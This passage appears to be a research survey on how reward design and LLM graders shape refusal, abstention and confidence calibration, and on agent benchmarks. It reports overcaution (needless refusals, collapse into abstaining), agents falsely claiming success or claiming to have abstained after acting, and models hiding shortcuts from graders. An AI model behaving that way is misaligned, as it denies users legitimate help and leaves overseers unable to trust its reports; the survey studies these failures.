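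Converting the judge's verdicts into rewards can penalize a refusal heavily. In each pairwise comparison, an attempt earns 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose three of the four attempts complete a borderline task equally well and the fourth refuses. If the judge prefers the completions, each of them earns 2 points and the refusal earns 0. After the standard group-relative calculation, each completion has an advantage of +0.58 and the refusal has −1.73, ignoring the smaller terms for format and length.

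A pointwise judge might have rated all four attempts appropriate. Every advantage would then have been zero, and training would have neither reinforced nor discouraged the refusal. The designers chose pairwise comparison because it separates attempts that a pointwise judge would score the same, but it can also strongly penalize an acceptable refusal.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how cautious the model was before training. Phi-4 initially refused many benign tasks, and the method reduced those refusals by 56%, though the paper reports some loss of safety. I think the penalty is easiest to defend for a model like that. A model that rarely refuses has less needless caution to remove, so a larger share of the penalized refusals may be warranted.

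Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, have the same goal but use different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the reward for the final answer depends on its safety. On harmless prompts, which they include so that the model won't learn to refuse everything, it is the average of a helpfulness score from GPT-5-mini and a score from a Skywork reward model. Refusals therefore get no general penalty, but any bias in the two helpfulness graders still affects the reward. Skywork models were among those that Fein and colleagues found to penalize hedges.

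Small changes in a judge's instructions can affect its verdicts even when nobody intends a penalty. In JudgeSense, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning made judges less consistent on all four tasks. Menezes and colleagues also cite *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), in which changing the prompt for a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge shifted the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. Refusal rates from two papers may therefore not be comparable even if both used the same judge.

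### Graders that favor refusals

By contrast, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that LLM judges rate refusals made on ethical grounds more favorably than people do, according to Menezes and colleagues' review of earlier work. Pasch calls this "moderation bias". It is consistent with Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's earlier finding that most judges rated a response as safer when it began with an apology.

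The March audit doesn't contradict this. Its judges had to recognize harmful content in responses that had confused another classifier, while Pasch studied how favorably judges rate refusals that give an ethical reason. A judge could overrate clear refusals and still mistake an indirect one for compliance.

Pasch's result also can't be read as an error rate, because people may dislike a warranted refusal and a judge may rate a needless one highly. To find out which is wrong, someone would have to label whether each request warranted a refusal, without using either set of ratings.

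Graders that measure only harm have a simpler bias. Kim and Kumar calculate the safety reward for a final answer as

safety reward = 1 − the highest harmfulness score in any category.

A refusal, a useful and safe alternative, and an irrelevant reply should all score close to 1 under this formula. The formula therefore rewards a model no more for finding a safe way to help than for refusing.

The test of clearly harmful prompts by Weidener and colleagues likewise counts an empty response as a refusal. It also counts responses that the provider's filter blocked, and every refusal by an Anthropic model in that test was a filter block. Blocking a harmful request protects the public whether the filter or the model does it. But when the filter does it, a score of 100% is weak evidence that the model itself recognized the danger.

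Menezes and colleagues' training experiments show what could happen if a developer selected models with such a grader. They tested three versions of their safety training on 16 harmful requests and 34 harmless ones:

| Version | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| v2 | 100% | 50.0% |
| v3 | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| v4 | 93.8% | 11.8% |

v2 scored highest on the harmful requests but refused half of the harmless ones. The researchers chose v4, which refused one fewer harmful request.

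## Training experiments that change the reward for abstaining

Researchers can test how rewards affect caution by training the same model several times on the same questions and varying only the reward for abstaining. The results mostly match the theory. Models nearly stop abstaining when it is rewarded no more than a wrong answer. When abstaining earns credit, they do it again, sometimes so often that they stop answering questions they would get right.

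### Binary and three-level rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two rewards under GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. The binary reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-level reward differs only in giving 0 for an abstention.

Suppose a group has two attempts, one wrong and one "I don't know". Under the binary reward, both get −1, so both advantages are zero and the update favors neither. Under the three-level reward, the wrong answer gets −1 and the abstention gets 0. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and the abstention has an advantage of +1.

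In larger groups, the effect of the three-level reward depends on the mix of answers. An abstention always earns 0, so its advantage has the opposite sign to the group's mean reward. With two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +0.30. With four right and two wrong, it has −0.30. Training therefore favors abstaining on questions that the model gets wrong more often than right, which is the threshold of one half that an error penalty of L = 1 should produce. (Wei and colleagues say that abstention loses out in any group with a right answer, but by their own formula this happens only when right answers outnumber wrong ones.)

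Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three similar benchmarks, with and without search results in the prompt. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks, in percent. The abstention rates are 100 minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Search results | Abstains: before training | After binary | After three-level | Right: before training | After binary | After three-level |
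|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | No | 15.9 | 0.8 | 68.5 | 22.7 | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| Qwen | Yes | 14.9 | 2.0 | 47.8 | 38.6 | 47.9 | 37.6 |
| Llama | No | 14.8 | 0.0 | 48.5 | 32.1 | 36.7 | 31.0 |
| Llama | Yes | 8.2 | 0.1 | 36.8 | 37.7 | 52.2 | 44.4 |

The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention and produced the most right answers in every row, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose it. The three-level reward gave fewer right answers than no training in three of the four rows, so some of the new abstentions replaced answers that would have been correct. But the attempts became more reliable. After three-level training, Llama with search results was right on 70% of the questions it attempted, compared with 52% after binary training. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the three-level version abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary version was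 wrong on nearly all of them.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, Llama's abstention rate on CRAG was 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%, and its share of wrong answers was 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8%. They recommend 0 because it gave the highest "truthfulness" score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Training with a reward of 0 for abstaining optimizes exactly that score. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, the +0.5 model would have scored highest.

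Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement training could also reduce abstention in mathematics, cutting a model's refusal rate on unanswerable problems by more than 80%. They then mixed unanswerable problems into the training data and gave 1 point for answering "I don't know" to those. Making a tenth of the data unanswerable restored much of the model's tendency to refuse. But "I don't know" still earned nothing on an answerable problem, however hard, so this reward teaches a model to recognize unanswerable problems rather than the limits of its own knowledge. The grader also looked for the exact words "I don't know." in the answer box, so a model that wrote "no solution exists" there would have earned nothing.

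### Full credit for stating uncertainty

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave an admission of uncertainty as much credit as a right answer. Their grader retrieves web documents and asks an LLM whether anything in the response contradicts them. The response earns 0 if the LLM finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. They call this reward binary because it has two values, but unlike binary grading, it gives "I don't know" the full point.

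After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a benchmark of factual questions, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while right answers fell only slightly, from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required an answer, the model got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so the training hadn't reduced its ability to recall facts. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it abstained 27.5% of the time, and its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

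Under this reward, an abstention never scores less than an answer, so a model could earn full marks by abstaining on everything. The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, may explain why the model still answered questions. In the idealized solution of the earlier illustration, outputs with equal rewards keep their original proportions to one another, and outputs with lower rewards become less likely. Suppose that on one question the starting model is right 80% of the time, wrong 18% and abstains 2%. If training removes the wrong answers, the model is right about 98% of the time. On another question, the starting model is right 1% of the time, wrong 94% and abstains 5%. Removing the wrong answers there makes it abstain about 83% of the time.

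This depends on the starting model's behavior and the strength of the KL penalty. In one test with a weak penalty, the model learned to write very short replies, which make few claims that the documents could contradict. Tripling the penalty prevented this. Chen and colleagues also stopped training whenever the score on a general-capability benchmark dropped by more than 10%, which would have caught some forms of excessive caution.

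### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is. The usual way to grade such a statement is the Brier score. If *c* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Brier score = (*c* − *y*)².

The Brier score is the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The score is "proper", meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 0.9 gives 0.33.

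Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the ordinary reward for correctness:

reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)².

Under reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a model that states its true chance *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This reward rises with *p*, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right.

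The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the evidence was sometimes incomplete. The table includes expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
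|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR made the model's confidence far more accurate while lowering its answer accuracy by 0.9 points. On other datasets, training for correctness alone made calibration worse than no training, while RLCR roughly halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its HotpotQA calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

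The balance between the two terms matters. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models with the Brier term alone and with twice its usual weight. With the Brier term alone, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell to almost nothing on all four datasets. Under that reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

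With double weight, the expected reward for an honest attempt is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below one half. A model then earns more reward on hard questions by giving up and reporting zero confidence. The table shows accuracy on the modified HotpotQA questions by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
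| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Some of the lost answers became "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward reduced accuracy to about zero on one set of math problems but had almost no effect on another, so models don't always find the strategy that a flawed reward favors.

### Collapse into abstention

Training with the three-level reward can fail. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions (NQ), a set of questions people typed into Google. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

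They trace this "abstention trap" to early training, when most of the groups from which a model learns about abstaining contain only abstentions and wrong answers. In such a group, abstentions always have a positive advantage, even if they earn only slightly more than errors. Abstention therefore spreads before the model has learned to produce more right answers. Once every attempt in every group is an abstention, the rewards are all equal, so the model can no longer learn to answer again.

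Gao and colleagues vary the reward based on the results of each group of attempts at a question. If at least one attempt is right, they treat the question as solvable and give −1 to both errors and abstentions. If no attempt is right, an abstention earns +1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use a plain binary reward, under which a group with only errors and abstentions produces no update. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. The table shows results on NQ, in percent.

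| Training reward | Llama: right | Abstains | Wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Binary | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Three-level | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

KARL kept more right answers than the three-level reward but also more wrong ones. It ranks first on Gao and colleagues' own combined score. With an error penalty of L = 1, it would score higher than the three-level reward for Llama but lower for Qwen, and at L = 3 it would score lower for both. KARL also counts a question as solvable when the model only guessed right by luck. If a model is right 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight answers will contain at least one right answer, and in those groups the reward will treat abstaining as an error.

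When the first stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining entirely and never started again in the second stage, where the new reward had no abstentions to reinforce. This fits the earlier result that training can't spread a trait that none of the model's outputs have.

Many developers would expect the KL penalty to prevent a collapse like this. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that it may not. Let *a* be the probability that a model answers a question, and let *v* be the log-odds of answering, which start at *v*0. For a single question,

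rate of change of *v* = *a*(1 − *a*) × [expected score for answering − β(*v* − *v*0)].

The last term is the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting model. It has the same multiplier, *a*(1 − *a*), as the push from the reward. The multiplier is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. So the pull that should bring the model back to answering also weakens as its answer rate approaches zero.

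If a model could adjust its behavior on each question separately, it would learn approximately the right policy, which is to answer questions with a positive expected score and skip the rest. It can collapse into abstaining on every question because the same parameters control the decision for many questions, so penalties on hard questions also discourage answers to easy ones. This happens only if abstaining is a separate action and answering everything loses points on average.

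The KL penalty for abstaining on every question is small. For a model that starts out answering 88% of the time, it is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.11 when β is 0.05, the top of the usual range. If the model is right 30% of the time when it answers, and scores 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0 for abstaining, its average score is about −0.35. It therefore gains 0.35 by abstaining on everything, and the rise in average reward towards zero looks like progress on a training chart.

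Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions and tracking 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering the tracked questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. The model still got 94% to 97% of them right when the researchers made it answer, so it hadn't forgotten the answers. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so the drop came from penalties on questions the model couldn't answer.

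A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model kept abstaining for about 6,000 steps, then partly recovered. Its median probability of answering easy questions returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65. Che and colleagues limited the model's first word to either answer or refuse, so collapse may proceed differently when a model can phrase an abstention freely.

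The condition about losing points on average may explain why models abstain far more after some runs than after others. For six runs with the three-level reward, the table compares the model's score before training (right minus wrong answers, in percentage points) with its abstention rate afterwards. The CRAG runs come from TruthRL and the NQ runs from KARL.

| Model | Questions | Score before training | Abstention after training |
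|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | CRAG with search results | +5.3 | 24.0% |
| Llama | CRAG without search results | −4.4 | 45.0% |
| Llama | NQ | −16.6 | 53.6% |
| Qwen | CRAG with search results | +10.6 | 32.3% |
| Qwen | CRAG without search results | −17.4 | 66.4% |
| Qwen | NQ | −21.5 | 83.0% |

Both models abstained more when their starting score was lower. Some of that is appropriate, since a model should abstain more on harder questions. The runs also differed in other ways. But Qwen's correct answers on NQ fell by almost half, from 23.0% to 11.9%, which is hard to explain as justified caution.

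Che and colleagues address this by removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and produces a confidence estimate, and the developer discards low-confidence answers only after training. The reward combines the Brier score with a more heavily weighted correctness term, for the reason Tan and colleagues' results illustrate. With this reward, the share of questions the 1.5B model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers used a small trained classifier to read the confidence from the model's internal activations. They didn't test whether confidence expressed in the model's written output would work as well.

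### Learning to follow a stated threshold

Each of these rewards builds in one level of caution. With an open rubric, one model should adjust to whatever threshold is given in the prompt. Moon found that small models without special training barely adjust. Wu and colleagues trained models on randomly chosen thresholds, but the models' error rates still hardly changed with the threshold.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the problem to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards within each group of attempts. Suppose six of eight attempts are wrong and two are abstentions. With an error penalty of 1, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each error gets −0.58. Raising the penalty to 9 leaves these advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation also grows ninefold. The threshold affects the advantages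 only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and those groups were rare. Che and colleagues derive a related result for models that seldom answer, which GRPO trains towards a threshold of one half whatever threshold the designer intended.

RLEC, a method from He and colleagues, leaves out the division. The penalty *t*/(1 − *t*) grows without limit as the threshold *t* approaches 1, so without the division the strictest prompts would dominate training. To prevent this, RLEC multiplies all rewards for a given threshold by (1 − *t*)^*b* and raises *b* from 0 to 1 during training. At *t* = 0.9, a right answer is worth 1 and an error −9 at the start, and 0.1 and −0.9 at the end. The ratio stays the same, so the model should answer the same questions throughout.

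The training worked, within limits. Across eight benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% as the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues restored the division, the model's abstention rate no longer depended on the threshold, which supports their explanation. In a separate test on competition math, the model responded to threshold changes as small as 0.01.

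But 81% is well short of the 90% threshold in the strictest prompt. The shortfall was worst on the obscure facts in SimpleQA-Verified, where accuracy on answered questions fell below the stated threshold by an average of 37 percentage points, even for a 30-billion-parameter model. There was no shortfall on grade-school math. A user who states a threshold of 0.9 will get a more cautious model, but can't count on 90% accuracy.

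RLCR can also serve users with different thresholds, since a developer can discard any answer whose stated confidence is below the user's threshold. He and colleagues prove that the RLCR reward equals twice the threshold rule's score averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, where a right answer at threshold *t* earns 1 − *t* and an error earns −*t*. In their comparison, RLCR had the higher average score with the 4B model (0.173 to 0.153), and RLEC had the higher average score with the 30B model (0.188 to 0.146).

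### Rewards that nobody designed

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers set the reward for abstaining and then trained fairly small models, mostly with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The results show what happens when abstaining reliably earns a set reward, but not how much less cautious a large model would become because of errors made by a grader in actual use. Such a grader might accept most abstentions and reject only those with unusual wording.

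In a side experiment, Wei and colleagues kept the three-level reward but replaced the LLM grader with a simple rule-based one. The trained model abstained on 96.4% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. The rules probably rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, which made abstaining safer than answering. If so, the grader caused excessive caution by marking good direct answers wrong, even though it had no bias for or against caution.

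A grader can also penalize disclosure without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer wants to penalize shortcuts, such as hard-coding the expected output of a test, but the grader detects them only when the model's written reasoning mentions them. The model can then avoid the penalty equally well by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Penalizing hedges carries a similar danger, because the model can remove the hedges without fixing the underlying problem.

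A model might also learn to work out what its grader favors. Højmark and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, that this is hard to detect. If a model learns that its grader favors a certain coding style and then adopts it, it may be doing so to satisfy the grader, or because it assumes that users like the style too. The researchers therefore trained versions of OpenAI's o3 on synthetic documents in which the grader favored one thing and the users or developers favored another. The versions came from different stages of a single training run without safety training, and the later ones followed the grader's preferences more.

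That study did not involve abstention, but its method could test whether a model trained with one of the rewards above has learned to admit ignorance or only to say "I don't know" when its grader rewards it. A researcher would teach the model that its grader now penalizes abstentions while its users still want them, then ask it questions it can't answer.

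## Tests of agents that should stop, ask or report failure

The training experiments above mostly used questions with short answers. An agent that works in a database or on a website has more ways to be careful, because it can ask the user, check a record before changing it, or stop and report what it couldn't do. Most agent benchmarks grade only the state of the system when the agent finishes, so they don't directly measure any of this.

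### Grading by the final state

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent in conversation with a simulated airline or shop customer, then compares the database with an annotated goal state. Suppose a customer with two bookings asks to cancel "my flight". One agent asks which booking the customer means and cancels that one, while another picks a booking at random. Half the time the second agent picks the right booking, and both agents then score 1 because their databases are identical.

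Asking still beats guessing here, with an average score of 1 against 0.5, because the simulated customer can answer the question. In a benchmark with nobody to ask, an agent that ends with a question has changed nothing and scores 0, while guessing still averages 0.5. Final-state grading therefore discourages questions mainly when the test includes no one to answer them.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe how three other benchmarks grade agents. AgentBench's database tasks compare a hash (a short fingerprint) of the final table with the correct hash, so an agent that correctly guessed a record's ID scores the same as one that looked it up. WebArena checks the final state of a website and limits the number of steps, so an agent that uses steps for verification may run out of them. GAIA grades only the final answer.

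*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says τ-bench's rule captures both whether the agent understood the task and whether it took the right actions. This overstates what the rule measures, because an agent can pass by guessing which flight the customer meant. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a state check accept every outcome a successful agent could produce, cover records the agent should have left alone, and require changes too complex to make by chance. These measures would catch an agent that cancels the right flight but also deletes another booking. They make lucky guesses rarer but give no extra credit to an agent that checked first.

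### One zero for very different failures

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) write in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that web-agent graders give the same zero to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a credit card, a remark Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian repeat in *Designing for Doubt*. For the project, called HAL, Kapoor's team ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 runs in total. They also used language models to search some of the agents' logs for behavior that the scores don't reflect.

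The leak is an example to illustrate how the scoring works, but the researchers do report a related mistake from the logs, in which agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. In either case, a developer can't tell from two agents' scores which one did the damage.

AssistantBench, one of HAL's benchmarks, includes instructions not to guess and to return a blank if the agent can't find the information. Some agents still raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns, while Claude Opus 4.1 lost accuracy because it withheld answers even after finding the right information.

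HAL also penalized some abstentions unintentionally. The software that ran the agents instructed them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful, which conflicted with the benchmark's instruction to leave the answer blank. Some models then put their explanation for abstaining in the answer field. The grader counted these explanations as wrong answers, which lowered the models' precision, the share of attempted answers that are right.

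HAL has since stopped adding new models to its leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability, according to its *Online Mind2Web* page.

### Agents that claim a success that didn't happen

Agents also get the same score whether they report a failure or hide it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs by eight models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent failed the task in 1,730 runs, all of which scored zero. In 616 of those, its closing message claimed a success that hadn't happened, such as a refund that isn't in the database. In 753, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer to a person, and the other 361 were ambiguous.

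Advani labeled the closing messages by matching them against two lists of text patterns. The first contains claims of completion, such as "successfully" and "has been", and the second contains admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human". A message that matched only the first list counted as a false success, and one that matched only the second counted as an honest failure. Messages that matched both or neither counted as ambiguous.

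To check the labels, a person classified 100 runs from each of the two main groups before seeing the automatic label. The person's labels matched the automatic ones on 91.5% of the runs (κ = 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In 11 of the 17 disagreements, the person thought the message was ambiguous. The second list also includes "I'm sorry" and "shall I proceed", so "honest failure" covers some agents that had stopped to wait for confirmation.

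τ²-bench should pass an agent that refuses when refusing is the right outcome, because the target database then normally contains no change. Many of the 753 agents had probably given up on tasks they could have finished, so these results don't show that the benchmark penalized 753 justified stops. Zero is a fair score for completion, but it doesn't reflect how the agent's report affects the customer, who can try again after hearing that a refund didn't go through but will wait if told that the money is on its way.

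The mix varied by domain:

| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In telecom, the simulated customer also has tools and can check the result, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only one domain works this way. The share of failures that were false successes also differed widely between models, at 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

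LLM judges can read the agent's closing message, but the judges in this study made the problem worse. Advani asked five of them, using five different prompts, whether the agent had completed the task. Given one false success and one honest failure drawn at random, a judge that scored only the outcome should rate each as the likelier failure about half the time, because both failed. These judges rated the false success as the likelier failure only 18% to 30% of the time. A developer who trained on their verdicts would reward false claims of success more than admissions of failure.

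In a smaller test of the effect of wording, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures to claim success but left the record of the agent's actions unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs in which the agent had originally admitted failure explicitly. Newer, stronger judges than those in the study are now available and may do better.

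### Agents that have to ask

Agents often don't ask for what they need, even when a simulated user is available. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark that hides some necessary information from the agent, reviewers read 100 attempts that ended after a single turn. In 99 of them, the agent made no substantive request, and in the other it asked about optional edits. The sample excluded attempts with longer conversations, so 99% isn't the rate for all attempts.

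In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm this does. They created three to five gaps in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database-query tasks by removing information, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. For example, a query might refer to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Most gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. The agent can question a simulated colleague, a language model that supplies the missing detail if the question targets one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

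When the models were given all the information, they solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. The table shows the results by domain.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
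| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

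The drop is partly this large because of how Trinh and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking, so an agent that never asks will almost always fail. An agent also has to resolve every gap in a task. If it resolves each of four gaps 60% of the time, independently, it resolves all four only 13% of the time. The benchmark shows that these models are bad at asking when they must, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary work requires asking.

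The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but in 45% of the cases the researchers classed as alignment failures, it recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B to ask questions. The model received 0.3 for each question that targeted an open gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Training on one domain used 120 tasks, with 30 held back for testing. The trained model found more of the gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more of the held-back tasks, although solving tasks earned no reward. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. With only 30 test tasks per domain, the size of these gains is uncertain.

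### Agents that should act on one task and stop on its twin

HiL-Bench covers only missing or conflicting instructions. Under the broader criterion in AgentAbstain, by Liu and colleagues, an agent should abstain when carrying out the request would be "incorrect, harmful, or epistemically unjustified". AgentAbstain's 263 pairs of tasks cover eight situations. In five, such as a missing detail or an inadequate set of tools, the agent can recognize the problem before it starts. In the other three, it discovers while working that a tool has failed, two sources conflict or the task has become risky.

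To pass the version of a task where it should abstain, an agent must explicitly refuse or ask a question in its final message, as judged by GPT-5.4. If the task involves changing something, the agent must also leave the critical action undone. About half of the task pairs only ask for information, so the judge's verdict alone determines the score. GPT-5.4 is also one of the 17 models the benchmark tests. Three annotators reviewed 100 of the pairs and rated 94% to 98% as well designed.

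| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tie for the best result, but Gemini acts too readily, while Claude errs about equally toward acting and toward holding back. A benchmark with only the first version of each task would have ranked Gemini 3 Flash above both.

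Some of the gap between the success rates for acting and abstaining comes from a strict definition of abstaining, which requires the agent to say clearly that it has stopped. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took no critical action but didn't meet this requirement. Counting those runs as correct would raise the success rate for abstaining from about 60% to 78%, close to the average for acting. The strict definition is defensible, because a user who hears nothing may assume that the job is done.

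In 19.7% of the runs, the agent neither abstained nor said that it should, and in 2.6% it took the action and then claimed to have abstained. Three models tried to send a bank transfer of $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. Agents were no more likely to abstain from tasks that would change something than from requests for information alone.

### Credit for doing nothing

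An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, because 38% of those tasks are impossible and an impossible task is marked as passed if the database is unchanged. Only 6% of the retail tasks are impossible, so the same agent would pass 6% of them. Zhu and colleagues found a similar flaw in WebArena, where an LLM judge accepts an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer is "N/A".

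In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) make the same complaint about τ²-bench, writing that the database comparison "rewards passivity on refusal tasks". The agent should change nothing on 24 of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. An agent that does nothing wouldn't necessarily pass all 24, because τ²-bench also checks for some required statements to the customer. To limit the problem, Yang and Shi report a separate pass rate for tasks that require a change.

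A grader that checks only whether the database is unchanged would pass an agent that does nothing to a non-refundable ticket but tells the customer "I've changed your ticket", just as it would pass a polite refusal. Advani's count of false successes covers only failed runs, so it would miss this case. In Yang and Shi's study, an LLM judge flagged forbidden actions or offers in 27 of the 415 airline runs that a single agent passed, though nobody checked the judge against human labels.

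Designers can avoid giving credit for doing nothing. In *MultiVerse*, an agent that gives one uninformative reply and makes no tool calls passes none of the 397 tasks.

### What a question costs

Asking too often is a failure too, since an agent that needs fifty answers per task may take longer to supervise than the task would take to do. To see when a question is worthwhile, let a correct result be worth 1 and a wrong action cost L. A question costs *c*, and its answer always lets the agent finish correctly. If the agent's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, asking is better when

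1 − *c* > *p* − (1 − *p*)L, which simplifies to *c* < (1 − *p*)(1 + L).

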